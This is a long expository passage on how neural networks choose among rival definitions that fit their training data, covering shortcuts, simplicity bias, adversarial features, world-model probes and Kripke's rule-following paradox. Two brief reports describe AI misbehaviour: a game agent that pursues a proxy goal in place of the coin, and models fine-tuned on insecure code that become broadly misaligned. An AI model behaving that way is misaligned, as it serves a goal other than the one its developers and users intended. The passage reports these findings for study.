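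### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

A preference for simple rules helps only if the intended definition is simpler than its rivals. Yang and colleagues study shortcuts, which they define as rules that fit every training input and have shorter descriptions than the intended rule. If a shortcut exists, a learner that always chooses the shortest rule that fits will never choose the intended one.

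In one example, the intended rule is to accept any block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. The training set contains every string of up to four digits, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. A lookup rule, "accept 01 and 0011 and nothing else", fits the training set but wrongly rejects 000111. Listing two short strings can easily take fewer bits than describing how to compare the lengths of two blocks.

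Their other example uses networks of points joined by lines, with two points marked. In the training examples to accept, the points form a single ring and the marked points are exactly opposite each other. In the examples to reject, the points form two separate rings with one marked point on each. The intended rule is to accept if the marked points are on the same ring and half its length apart. But "accept if a path joins the marked points" also fits every example, and it is simpler. The two rules give different answers when the marked points are side by side on a single ring.

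More data would fix the problem with the lookup rule if it included longer strings, because the list grows with every new string and the intended rule does not. The connectivity rule would still fit any number of larger rings of the same two kinds, so the only evidence against it would be an input on which it and the intended rule give different outputs. The description-length guarantee still holds in both cases, because it is a guarantee of low error on inputs from the training source, and the shortcut makes no errors there.

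Yang and colleagues developed these examples to explain a difference between two kinds of language model. Both evaluate nested arithmetic such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of every result. A chain-of-thought model writes all its working in one long sequence and can read all of it at every step. A recursive model starts a new sequence for each subproblem, such as squaring 4, and passes back only the answer.

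Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate a recursive one with a constant factor more parameters. It can therefore represent the intended rule, and its guarantee for inputs from the training source is almost as good. But it can also use anything else in the sequence. Suppose it fits the training data with a rule that reads the whole sequence and is shorter than any rule that fits the data by reading only the current subproblem. They prove that it must then answer at least one training subproblem correctly within the full sequence but differently when that subproblem appears alone. If its answers never changed in this way, the same rule would also work on the subproblems alone, so the shortest rule that reads only the current subproblem could not be longer than this one.

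To test whether trained models behave like this, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a number returned by a deeply nested subproblem always equalled the final answer, and the chain-of-thought model had access to that number but the recursive model did not. Both models scored 100% on new problems from the same source. When the researchers broke the link, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers were the planted number. The recursive model still scored 87.3%. Across six such tests, 70% to 99% of the chain-of-thought model's answers were the ones the shortcut predicts, so most of its mistakes came from consistently applying another rule.

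The recursive model did better because the researchers knew that the answer to a subproblem depends only on that subproblem, so they hid everything else from the model. Similarly, someone who already knew that the corner pixel of every photo was irrelevant could crop it out to prevent a classifier of cats and dogs from relying on it.

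## Which definitions networks adopt in experiments

Experimenters can find out which definition a trained network follows by building separating inputs. Two early experiments made this approach well known. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. The networks tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.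 They call this goal misgeneralization, a disputed term, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

Later work has revised the texture result. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the design of the test favoured its outcome. The clock texture filled the background as well as the aeroplane, and it carried colour and pieces of outline with it. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photos and measured how much accuracy was left. ResNet50, a standard image network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83% when they cut each photo into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the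 overall outline. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up the object's parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. After training with a modern recipe, ResNet50 kept 62% on the finer grid. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

Both results can be true, because pictures with conflicting cues test which cue a network follows, while pictures with one cue missing test whether it needs that cue. A network might follow the clock texture when the cues conflict and still recognise most aeroplanes without any texture. But the simple claim that these networks define objects by texture no longer holds. The cue that matters most also varies with the subject. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

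The coin result has held up better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication, and that a small change in the training levels removes the problem. When the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the original way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of those coins may have been ones the agent happened to run into. The same researchers tried a method that lets an agent keep learning in the new levels without reward information. Their agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

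### Predicting the choice from the amount of data

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) try to use the number of training examples to predict which feature a network will rely on. Their networks classify handwritten digits as below 5 or as 5 or more. The digit's shape, its colour and a watermark in the last column of pixels can all carry information about the label.

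The prediction treats a network as if it were compressing the labels. A rule costs $L$ bits to describe, and then $c$ bits for each label, depending on how well it predicts them. For $N$ images the total is

$$L + cN.$$

A rule that is longer but predicts better therefore becomes the cheaper one when $N$ passes

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{long}} - L_{\text{short}}}{c_{\text{short}} - c_{\text{long}}}.$$

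In one experiment, networks classified images of digits whose shape always matched the label and whose colour matched it in 75% of images. Recording each label takes about 0.81 bits if only the colour is known, and none if the digit is read perfectly. If the shape rule took, say, 1,000 bits more to describe than the colour rule, using shape would give a shorter total description of the rule and labels once there were more than about 1,230 images. As predicted, networks with few training images relied on colour and networks with many relied on shape.

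In another experiment, more data led the networks away from the intended definition. The shape matched the label in only 85% of images. Colour alone did not predict the label, because half of the images used red for "5 or more" and the other half used green. But a network could use the watermark to tell which colour code applied, once it had memorised 50 random patterns for each code. The networks used shape when trained on a moderate number of images, and switched to the watermark when trained on a large number.

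Marty and colleagues repeated this with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermark patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks moved gradually from one feature to the other where the theory predicts a sudden jump. These were very small networks on a toy task. The predictions also relied on measurements of the networks themselves. To estimate the description length of the shape rule, the researchers trained the same kind of network on images where only shape was informative, and measured how slowly it learned. "Simple" here therefore means quick for this network to learn. The experiment shows that one can predict which feature a network will use from how fast it learns each one alone, but it doesn't show that networks favour rules with short descriptions in a language we choose.

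Colour and shape were not strictly rival definitions in this experiment, because the colour rule got a quarter of the training labels wrong. When two definitions fit equally well, the formula's denominator is zero, so there is no switching point. At every $N$, the network adopts the rule that is easier to learn, as in the red-pixel case.

### Varied words favour the general rule

More varied data can help where more of the same cannot. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers on short sequences of arbitrary words that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. After "dog cat dog, sun moon" the right continuation is "sun", because the third word repeats the first. After "dog cat cat, sun moon" it is "moon". (They used numbered tokens, so these words are only an illustration.)

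In the most biased version of the training data, half the words appeared only in the A role and half only in the B role. The networks could then learn to compare the third word with the first two, or they could memorise which words are A-words. For example, a network could repeat the first word of the new pair whenever the third word of the example is an A-word. Both rules fit every training prompt. To test which rule a network had learned, Li and Webb swapped the roles at test time. If "cat" and "moon" were B-words in training, the prompt "cat dog cat, moon sun" should still give "moon", but the memorised rule gives "sun".

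Networks trained on 100 words with this full bias did well on ordinary test prompts but failed the reversed ones. Networks with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test at every level of bias. Li and Webb describe the first group as using statistical shortcuts and the second as using symbolic mechanisms. Their result is consistent with networks favouring rules that have shorter descriptions, since a list of A-words gets longer as the vocabulary grows, while a rule that compares two words stays the same length. However, they did not measure description lengths.

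They also computed the network's average internal activity at the third word for each pattern, swapped one average for the other, and counted how often the network's answer changed to the one the opposite pattern requires. This flip rate should be high if the network represents the pattern itself. They measured it when a network first reached 95% accuracy, on training data without any bias in the words' roles.

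| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 words, 2 patterns | 0% |
| 100 words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 words or more, 2 patterns | close to 100% |

A low flip rate shows that this intervention doesn't work on the network, but not which other rule the network follows. The reversed prompts are better evidence of that. But the flip rate can show that a network has replaced one definition with another while its accuracy stayed the same. When Li and Webb kept training the networks with 50 or 100 words long after their accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate eventually rose sharply.

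A high flip rate required neither a large network nor a special design. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the flip rate when accuracy converged was 0% for a network with 86 million parameters and 96% for one with about half a million. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. A plain network without attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate the words in a sequence, reached a flip rate of 100% with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

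### The inductive bias probe

In all of these experiments, the researchers built in the rival definitions themselves. It is harder to tell what a network has learned when it predicts its training material almost perfectly and could do so in several ways. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (a foundation model is one that developers train on a broad task and then adapt to others), Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) propose teaching the network something new from very few examples and observing how it handles inputs the examples don't cover. Many functions will fit the new examples, so the ones the network learns reveal its inductive bias.

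The test needs a proposed world model, which is a rule $\phi$ that assigns each input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$. In the simplest case the researchers label every state 0 or 1 at random. They fine-tune the network on 100 inputs with these labels, which means that they continue its training on the new task, and then record its answers $\hat m_D(x)$ on other inputs, where $D$ is the set of labelled examples. They repeat this with 100 random labellings. The first measure, R-IB, is the inductive bias towards respecting state:

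$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big).$$

It is the chance that two inputs in the same state get the same answer. The other measure is D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state:

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

It is the chance that two inputs in different states get different answers.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line, and each input is a list of moves. The state is the walker's final position. Take four inputs:

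- $a$: right (position 2)
- $b$: right, stay (position 2)
- $c$: right, right (position 3)
- $d$: right, right, stay (position 3)

There are four ways to label the two positions. The table shows how three hypothetical models answer $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, in that order. One answers according to position. Another answers according to the number of moves, and treats every list of two or more moves as if it ended at position 3. The last gives every input the label of position 2.

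| Model goes by | Both labels 0 | Position 2 is 0, position 3 is 1 | Position 2 is 1, position 3 is 0 | Both labels 1 | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Number of moves | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Nothing | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two pairs share a state, $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$, which makes eight comparisons over the four labellings. The model that counts moves gives matching answers in six of them, so its R-IB is 3/4. The other four pairs differ in state, which makes sixteen comparisons, and the move-counting model gives different answers in four of them. The model that uses position has a D-IB of only 1/2, because random labels for two positions match half the time.

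Both measures are necessary, because a model that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB. A model that tosses a coin has an expected D-IB of 1/2, the same as the model that goes by position. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect performance and 0 is the performance of an uninformative model.

### Walkers, boards and planets

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, either for walkers like this one or in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. For Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The networks' top predictions were always legal for the walker and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. The researchers then ran the probe on these networks and, to see what the next-move training contributed, on networks that started from random weights.

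| Network | Walker, 5 positions: R-IB | D-IB | Othello: R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The LSTM and Mamba-2 read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary. Scores were high with only two positions on the line and fell as the researchers added more. In Othello, the trained transformer was no better than the one with random weights at treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it was worse at distinguishing different boards.

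Vafa and colleagues then tested a rival definition. Different boards can allow the same set of legal moves, and a network that has learned only to predict moves might group boards by that set. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves. All five kinds of network had a gap in this direction in both settings. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. This is good evidence that the networks lean towards the rival definition, but they do not fully follow it, since a network that grouped boards purely by legal moves would have scored near zero on the pairs that share them.

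The orbital experiment has the same structure but uses continuous quantities. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses fits such data, and so does Newton's account, which derives the orbits from a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them, $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. In Newton's account, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on simple functions of that state, it gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

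Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems they got five formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple method with access to the true state led to Newton's law all five times. They call the network's laws nonsensical and conclude that it had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one law. In a smaller test, they gave three leading language models of 2025 the orbit of a planet and 10 of 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but those models are well behind current ones, and a great many rules fit ten unexplained numbers.

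### Replies to the probe

In the main reply on planets, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem was how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code. The network had to learn which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as plain numbers and added some noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating.

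The amount of history given to the network determined what it computed. Liu and colleagues measured how well a weighted sum of its internal activity matched various quantities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Positions visible to the network | Ellipse quantities | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues call the networks given a long history Keplerian and those given a short one Newtonian. This result undermines the idea that transformers can't learn Newton's account, but it supports the broader point that accurate prediction doesn't show which account a network has learned. The Keplerian networks made smaller errors, though Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian ones have found the mechanism and would cope with unfamiliar situations. For a single planet around a sun, the two accounts agree on every orbit. Orbits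 alone therefore can't show that the ellipse is the wrong account, and a test has to use something else, such as the force.

Liu and colleagues read quantities out of a network but did not run the probe on it. That difference also matters for Othello, where other researchers had reached a more favourable conclusion. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises several studies of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the game. These studies found that the network uses an internal record of the board to predict legal moves, and that editing the record changes the predictions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked how accurately one can read the board from the network's activity. A linear readout that labelled squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" was right about 99% of the time, far more often than one could be by remembering where players placed discs and ignoring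 the flips. A linear readout in terms of black and white was right only about 75% of the time, which remembering only the placements would explain.

So Othello-GPT does represent the board. Vafa and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several different groupings may be readable from the same network, and that reading one out doesn't show that the network builds on it when it learns something new. The two findings are compatible, but the low scores shouldn't be relied on too heavily, partly because they depend on the details of the fine-tuning. The Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363 with 10 labelled examples, but 0.578 and 0.853 with 500. Training on moves also helped a great deal on some new tasks that depend on the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, against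 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Across the networks, higher scores on the probe went with better results on such tasks, but this transformer had evidently learned more about the board than its scores suggest.

### When the definition changes during training

Li and Webb's networks changed their definition once, late in training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that large language models can switch back and forth between definitions. They tested OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families with many published checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training). In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run from 1 to 32 in order, followed by an unsolved sum such as 68 − 62. "Solve the sum" gives 6, and "add one to the last answer" gives 33.

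The language model OLMo3-32B solved 81% of the sums after training on 2.17 trillion tokens of text, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues describe this as mode-hopping between "parrot-like" and "intelligence-like" computation.

They checked several less interesting explanations:

- The models' results on ten common datasets, which include maths word problems, stayed steady throughout training, so the swings are not general noise.
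- The test compares the probabilities of set answers, so trouble with the answer format can't explain the result. The swings also appear in the probabilities themselves, not just in the count of right answers.
- One further training step barely changed the answers, even with an unusually large step size.
- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow solutions compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one wins. In a small experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on text from stretches that had favoured one of the two readings, and the model stayed with that reading. When they used random text instead, the model kept switching between the two.

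Whether 4 is a failure depends on how the prompt should be read. Every solved sum in it fits both rules, so answering 4 contradicts none of them. The model also followed the counting rule consistently at 2.19 trillion tokens. If it had chosen at random between the sum and the next number, it would have given the sum about half the time, but it never did. Nor had it forgotten how to do arithmetic, given its steady results on maths problems.

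One can still argue for 8, because the counting rule makes the text of every question irrelevant, and most people would assume that someone who writes "68 − 60" wants the difference. But most people would also notice that 32 answers in a row had come in perfect order, and the researchers deliberately included both patterns.

Other tests in the same suite are not ambiguous in this way. In one, the examples label good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", so a model that still calls good reviews "positive" contradicts the examples. Another gives no examples, only a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer, that the ball costs \$0.10, is wrong because the bat would then cost \$1.10 and the two together \$1.20. Wen and colleagues count all of these answers as parrot-like, but only some of them follow a rule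 that fits the prompt.

The term "mode" is also too general for what the data show, because a checkpoint that follows the examples on one dataset may not do so on another. Across checkpoints, the correlation between two sets of film reviews with swapped labels was only 0.43, though it was strong between paraphrases of the same reviews. Larger models were more consistent and followed the general rule more often, whereas in Li and Webb's experiment with 50 words the smaller network learned it first. Simplicity did not explain which rule a model followed either. Wen and colleagues tested several measures of how complex a model's internal solution is. The measures' average correlations with generalisation ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, not much better than the 0.4 from a random baseline.

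Fine-tuning produced reversals as well. Earlier research had found that models trained to write insecure code can start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow rule about code and a broad one about behaving badly. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints of the same model on the same insecure code and measured the change in the probability of misaligned answers. The change switched repeatedly between positive and negative across checkpoints, with some becoming more misaligned and others slightly safer, so an experiment on a single checkpoint could have found either effect.

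### Features that people cannot see

The rival definitions so far are all ones a person can state. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers also use features people can't perceive. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to people, but a network now classifies it as something else. Most researchers had treated adversarial examples as aberrations.

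Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that gives a number for each image. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this remains true after the worst small alteration $\delta$ that an adversary could make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

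Useful features that fail this condition are non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for any useful feature, robust or not.

To test whether networks use such features, the researchers built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each photo in a dataset, they chose a new label, such as "cat" for a photo of a dog, and altered the photo imperceptibly until a standard network classified it that way. In one version they chose the new labels at random, so that a picture's label had almost nothing to do with what people see in it. A new network trained on these pictures had good accuracy on ordinary photos with ordinary labels.

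The new network learned something about real cats from the altered photos, so the alterations can't have exploited only quirks of the original network. The faint patterns that made the original network classify a dog photo as a cat must also occur in photos of cats. On ordinary photos, a definition of "cat" based on these patterns largely agrees with one based on what people see, but the two disagree on the altered photos. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability to such alterations is a "human-centric phenomenon", since only people have a reason to prefer ears and tails to other features that predict equally well. They accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

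In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts the experiment but rejects the choice between error and real feature. He suggests that these features may be artefacts, which are useful for prediction but come partly from the instrument. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the light came from, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot is not noise, because it accurately marks where the jump is, but it comes from the approximation and gives a false value for the signal there.

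Buckner connects this with Goodman's riddle. If features that people can't see predict better than our inborn sense of similarity does, a follower of Quine has reason to adopt them. But that is risky while nobody can tell artefacts from real features that humans can't perceive, like the colours that some birds see. Buckner proposes looking for the same feature with many different methods, since an artefact should depend on the method that produces it. He also proposes intervening on the feature to see whether anything else in the world changes.

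*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) in effect carries out the first check by comparing robust and non-robust features across four ways of training a network, including learning from labels. In Ilyas and colleagues' supervised test on CIFAR-10, the two kinds of feature are almost equally useful, scoring 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones. Under the least favourable of the four methods, robust features still score 0.791, but non-robust ones score only 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, the scores are 0.672 and 0.134. The usefulness of non-robust features therefore depends much more on the training method, as Buckner would expect of artefacts, although it does not fall to zero.

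Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network's internal activity represents more features than it has dimensions to keep apart. Small changes to many overlapping features can then add up to a large effect. In toy models, reducing superposition made networks more robust. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition both in toy models and in ResNet18, a real image network.

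*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to the one from 2019. Adversarial training makes a network stop using its non-robust features, and it needs less superposition because it has fewer features to represent. On an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. This explains how a network can move from a definition people can't follow to one they can. It doesn't settle Buckner's question, because a network might drop a real but fragile feature for the same reason it drops an artefact.

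## What it takes for an output to be an error

If a network can follow a definition that nobody intended, or even one that nobody can perceive, it is unclear what would count as the network being wrong. A short argument concludes that it never is:

1. For any finite record of a network's outputs, some definition makes all of them correct.
2. An output is an error only if it breaks the definition that the network follows.
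3. The outputs alone fix which definition that is.

So no output is ever an error.

The conclusion can't be right, since it would also apply to a network with random weights and to a broken calculator. But each premise is somewhat plausible, and it isn't obvious which one is false.

### A definition for every record

Ebtekar and colleagues counted the functions that agree with a set of correct outputs. The same reasoning applies to any outputs a network gave, correct or not, so every record of outputs fits some definition.

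Even inconsistent answers to the same question can fit a definition. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may answer a sum with 125 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. No function of the sum alone fits both answers, but a definition that also depends on the day does, just as the definition of "grue" depends on a date.

So the premise is true but very weak. The earlier program memorises its training photos and tosses a coin for all others. After it has labelled fifty new photos, some definition makes all fifty answers correct, but the coin has an even chance of disagreeing with that definition on the next photo. The definition fits the fifty answers but played no part in producing them, so we have no reason to say that the program was following it.

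*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post, points out that in one sense a language model always follows a rule. It converts the input into a list of numbers, repeatedly multiplies the list by huge matrices and produces an output. We usually want to know whether this complicated rule reduces to a simple one, such as addition, on the inputs we care about. Determining this is, according to the post, a very hard theoretical problem.

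### Plus and quus

The premise that outputs fix the definition runs into an argument that the American philosopher Saul Kripke found in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein and published in 1982. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5, because what you have always meant by "+" is a function called quus:

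$$\text{quus}(x, y) = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic doubts neither your arithmetic nor your memory. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and asks only what makes it true that you used "+" to mean addition. The sceptic admits that it is wild to suggest you meant quus, but if the suggestion is false, some fact about you must make it false.

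The same doubt arises if you say you learned a general method, because any instruction has to be applied to new cases. Suppose you learned to add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" you meant "quount", which matches counting for every heap you have dealt with so far but differs for larger ones. Engineers who write down what they want a classifier to do face the same problem, because their definition also has to be applied to photos they have never considered.

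David Lewis thought that the natural properties he believed in could settle whether someone means addition or quaddition. He wrote that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" than addition, which makes it less eligible to be what someone means. Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both mathematical functions and the properties that figure in laws of nature.

If past outputs don't fix a definition, something else must do so for an output to count as an error. Otherwise the network follows no definition, and its outputs can't violate one. Kripke's sceptic draws the corresponding conclusion about people, that nobody means anything by any word.

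### What a person or a network would do

The most discussed candidate is a person's dispositions, which cover what they would do as well as what they have done. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Likewise, perhaps you meant plus because you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked you earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the problems that very large numbers and mistakes pose for this proposal.

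Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and then every answer you would ever give fits both. Simon Blackburn replied that an ordinary glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay on the way there, and that your dispositions might similarly extend to enormous numbers. Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without being any different, whereas you would need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. You could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this doesn't show that you have the potential to be world champion.

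The problem of mistakes arises even for small numbers. Smith always forgets to carry, and gives 28 as the answer to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition by "+" and gets the answer wrong. But if Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means, then Smith means a function for which 28 is the correct answer.

Networks do much better with the first difficulty. A classifier's weights fix its output for every image it can accept. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, so there are

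$$256^{3072} \approx 10^{7398}$$

possible images. Nobody will ever run a classifier on more than a tiny fraction of them, but the weights already determine its answer to each one, and it doesn't need a bigger brain or a longer life to give it. No quus-like rule can match everything the classifier would do and still differ from it on an image of the right size. (The difficulty returns for inputs that don't fit. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so its dispositions don't settle how it would add two numbers that exceed the limit.)

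Treating a network's definition as the function its weights compute does not help explain mistakes, because every answer the network gives is then correct, even when it calls a frog a truck. The complete set of outputs does fix a definition, as the no-error argument requires, but no output could violate it.

Kripke argued that calling a machine's behaviour a fault assumes a standard. As a physical object, a machine simply does what it does, and we need the designer's intentions to say which of its behaviours are breakdowns. His argument also applies to hardware faults, as when a bad memory chip makes a network's output differ from what its weights would normally produce.

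In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren tried to explain how people can make mistakes without appealing to their intentions. On Warren's account, Jones means addition if Jones is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the great majority of normal situations, where Jones isn't, for example, drunk or exhausted. "Stably" means that the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as the number of questions grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones might mean one of infinitely many other functions and reliably get it wrong, and that it is hard to define "normal" situations so that they exclude all these possibilities without mentioning what Jones means. The account also doesn't help with Smith, who is sober and consistent.

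Even so, Warren's distinction is useful for networks. If a classifier calls only one of a thousand cat images with yellow corners a dog, we can treat that answer as a slip. If it calls all of them dogs, the answers form a pattern, and Warren's account gives no reason to call any of them a slip.

Another option is to look inside the network. *Causal abstraction* means matching the variables of a simple algorithm to parts of a network's activity, so that changing one of those parts has the effect the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that nearly implements such an algorithm but treats two inputs as the same when the algorithm distinguishes them. It is natural to say that the network has misrepresented those inputs, which may help explain why it gives the wrong label.

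Identifying an algorithm that the network nearly implements helps, because it uses evidence that the outputs don't contain. But we still have to choose which algorithm to compare the network with. It implements its own full calculation perfectly, so it counts as misrepresenting something only if we prefer the simpler algorithm and accept that the network sometimes departs from it.

Counting the bits needed to describe a network's answers doesn't settle whether unexpected outputs are errors or follow a different definition. Suppose 9,990 of a network's 10,000 answers follow a simple rule. Picking out each of the ten exceptions takes about 13 bits, whether we list them as errors or write them into a longer definition. Exceptions that came from a part of the network that normally does something else would be better evidence of error. By that test, the reversed-pixel classifier makes no error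 with a yellow-cornered cat, because it carries out its own algorithm exactly.

### Agreement with other people

In the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, no fact about an individual settles what they mean. But people are still entitled to say that Jones means plus by "+" if Jones's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. This practice is useful because, for example, it lets people buy five apples from a grocer and get five. Someone who had always lived alone on an island would have no one else's answers to compare with their own. Whatever seemed right to them would be right, so they could not be mistaken about their own words.

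On this view, a network that outputs "dog" for a yellow-cornered cat is wrong, because people who look at the cat say "cat". People were also entitled to say that the reversed-pixel classifier meant cat by "cat" as long as they had shown it only photos with red corners, but they had to withdraw that claim later.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two criticisms of Kripke's account. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who thought Kripke had misread Wittgenstein, argued in 1984 that following a rule requires a regular practice over time, which a person alone on an island could have. Blackburn objected that a community is no better off than an individual, because its dispositions are also finite and so fit both plus and a version of quus that differs only for numbers nobody could reach. He mentioned that a community also has no way to separate what seems right from what is right if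 the islander has none.

Blackburn's objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain what meaning is in terms of agreement. It matters less to an engineer, who can compare a network's answers with people's without knowing how the word "cat" got its meaning. But the engineer still has to decide whose agreement counts. Li and colleagues' bracket networks fell into clusters, and a network that accepts ")(" agrees with the others in its cluster but disagrees with those in another.

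Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, instead treats disagreement as a sign that something has gone wrong, without making the majority right by definition. People who act together and teach one another come to see that if they disagree about whether something has a property, at least one of them is not working properly. Pettit also says that following a rule involves trying to conform to it. Much of the time people rely on habit, but they are ready to correct it, as when someone bites into what they took for a tomato, tastes pepper and looks again.

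An ordinary image classifier has nothing like this readiness, because it calculates an answer once and stops. On Pettit's account, it doesn't follow a rule, although it may behave as if it did, and its outputs can be errors only by the standards of the people who use it.

### Horses, cows and dark nights

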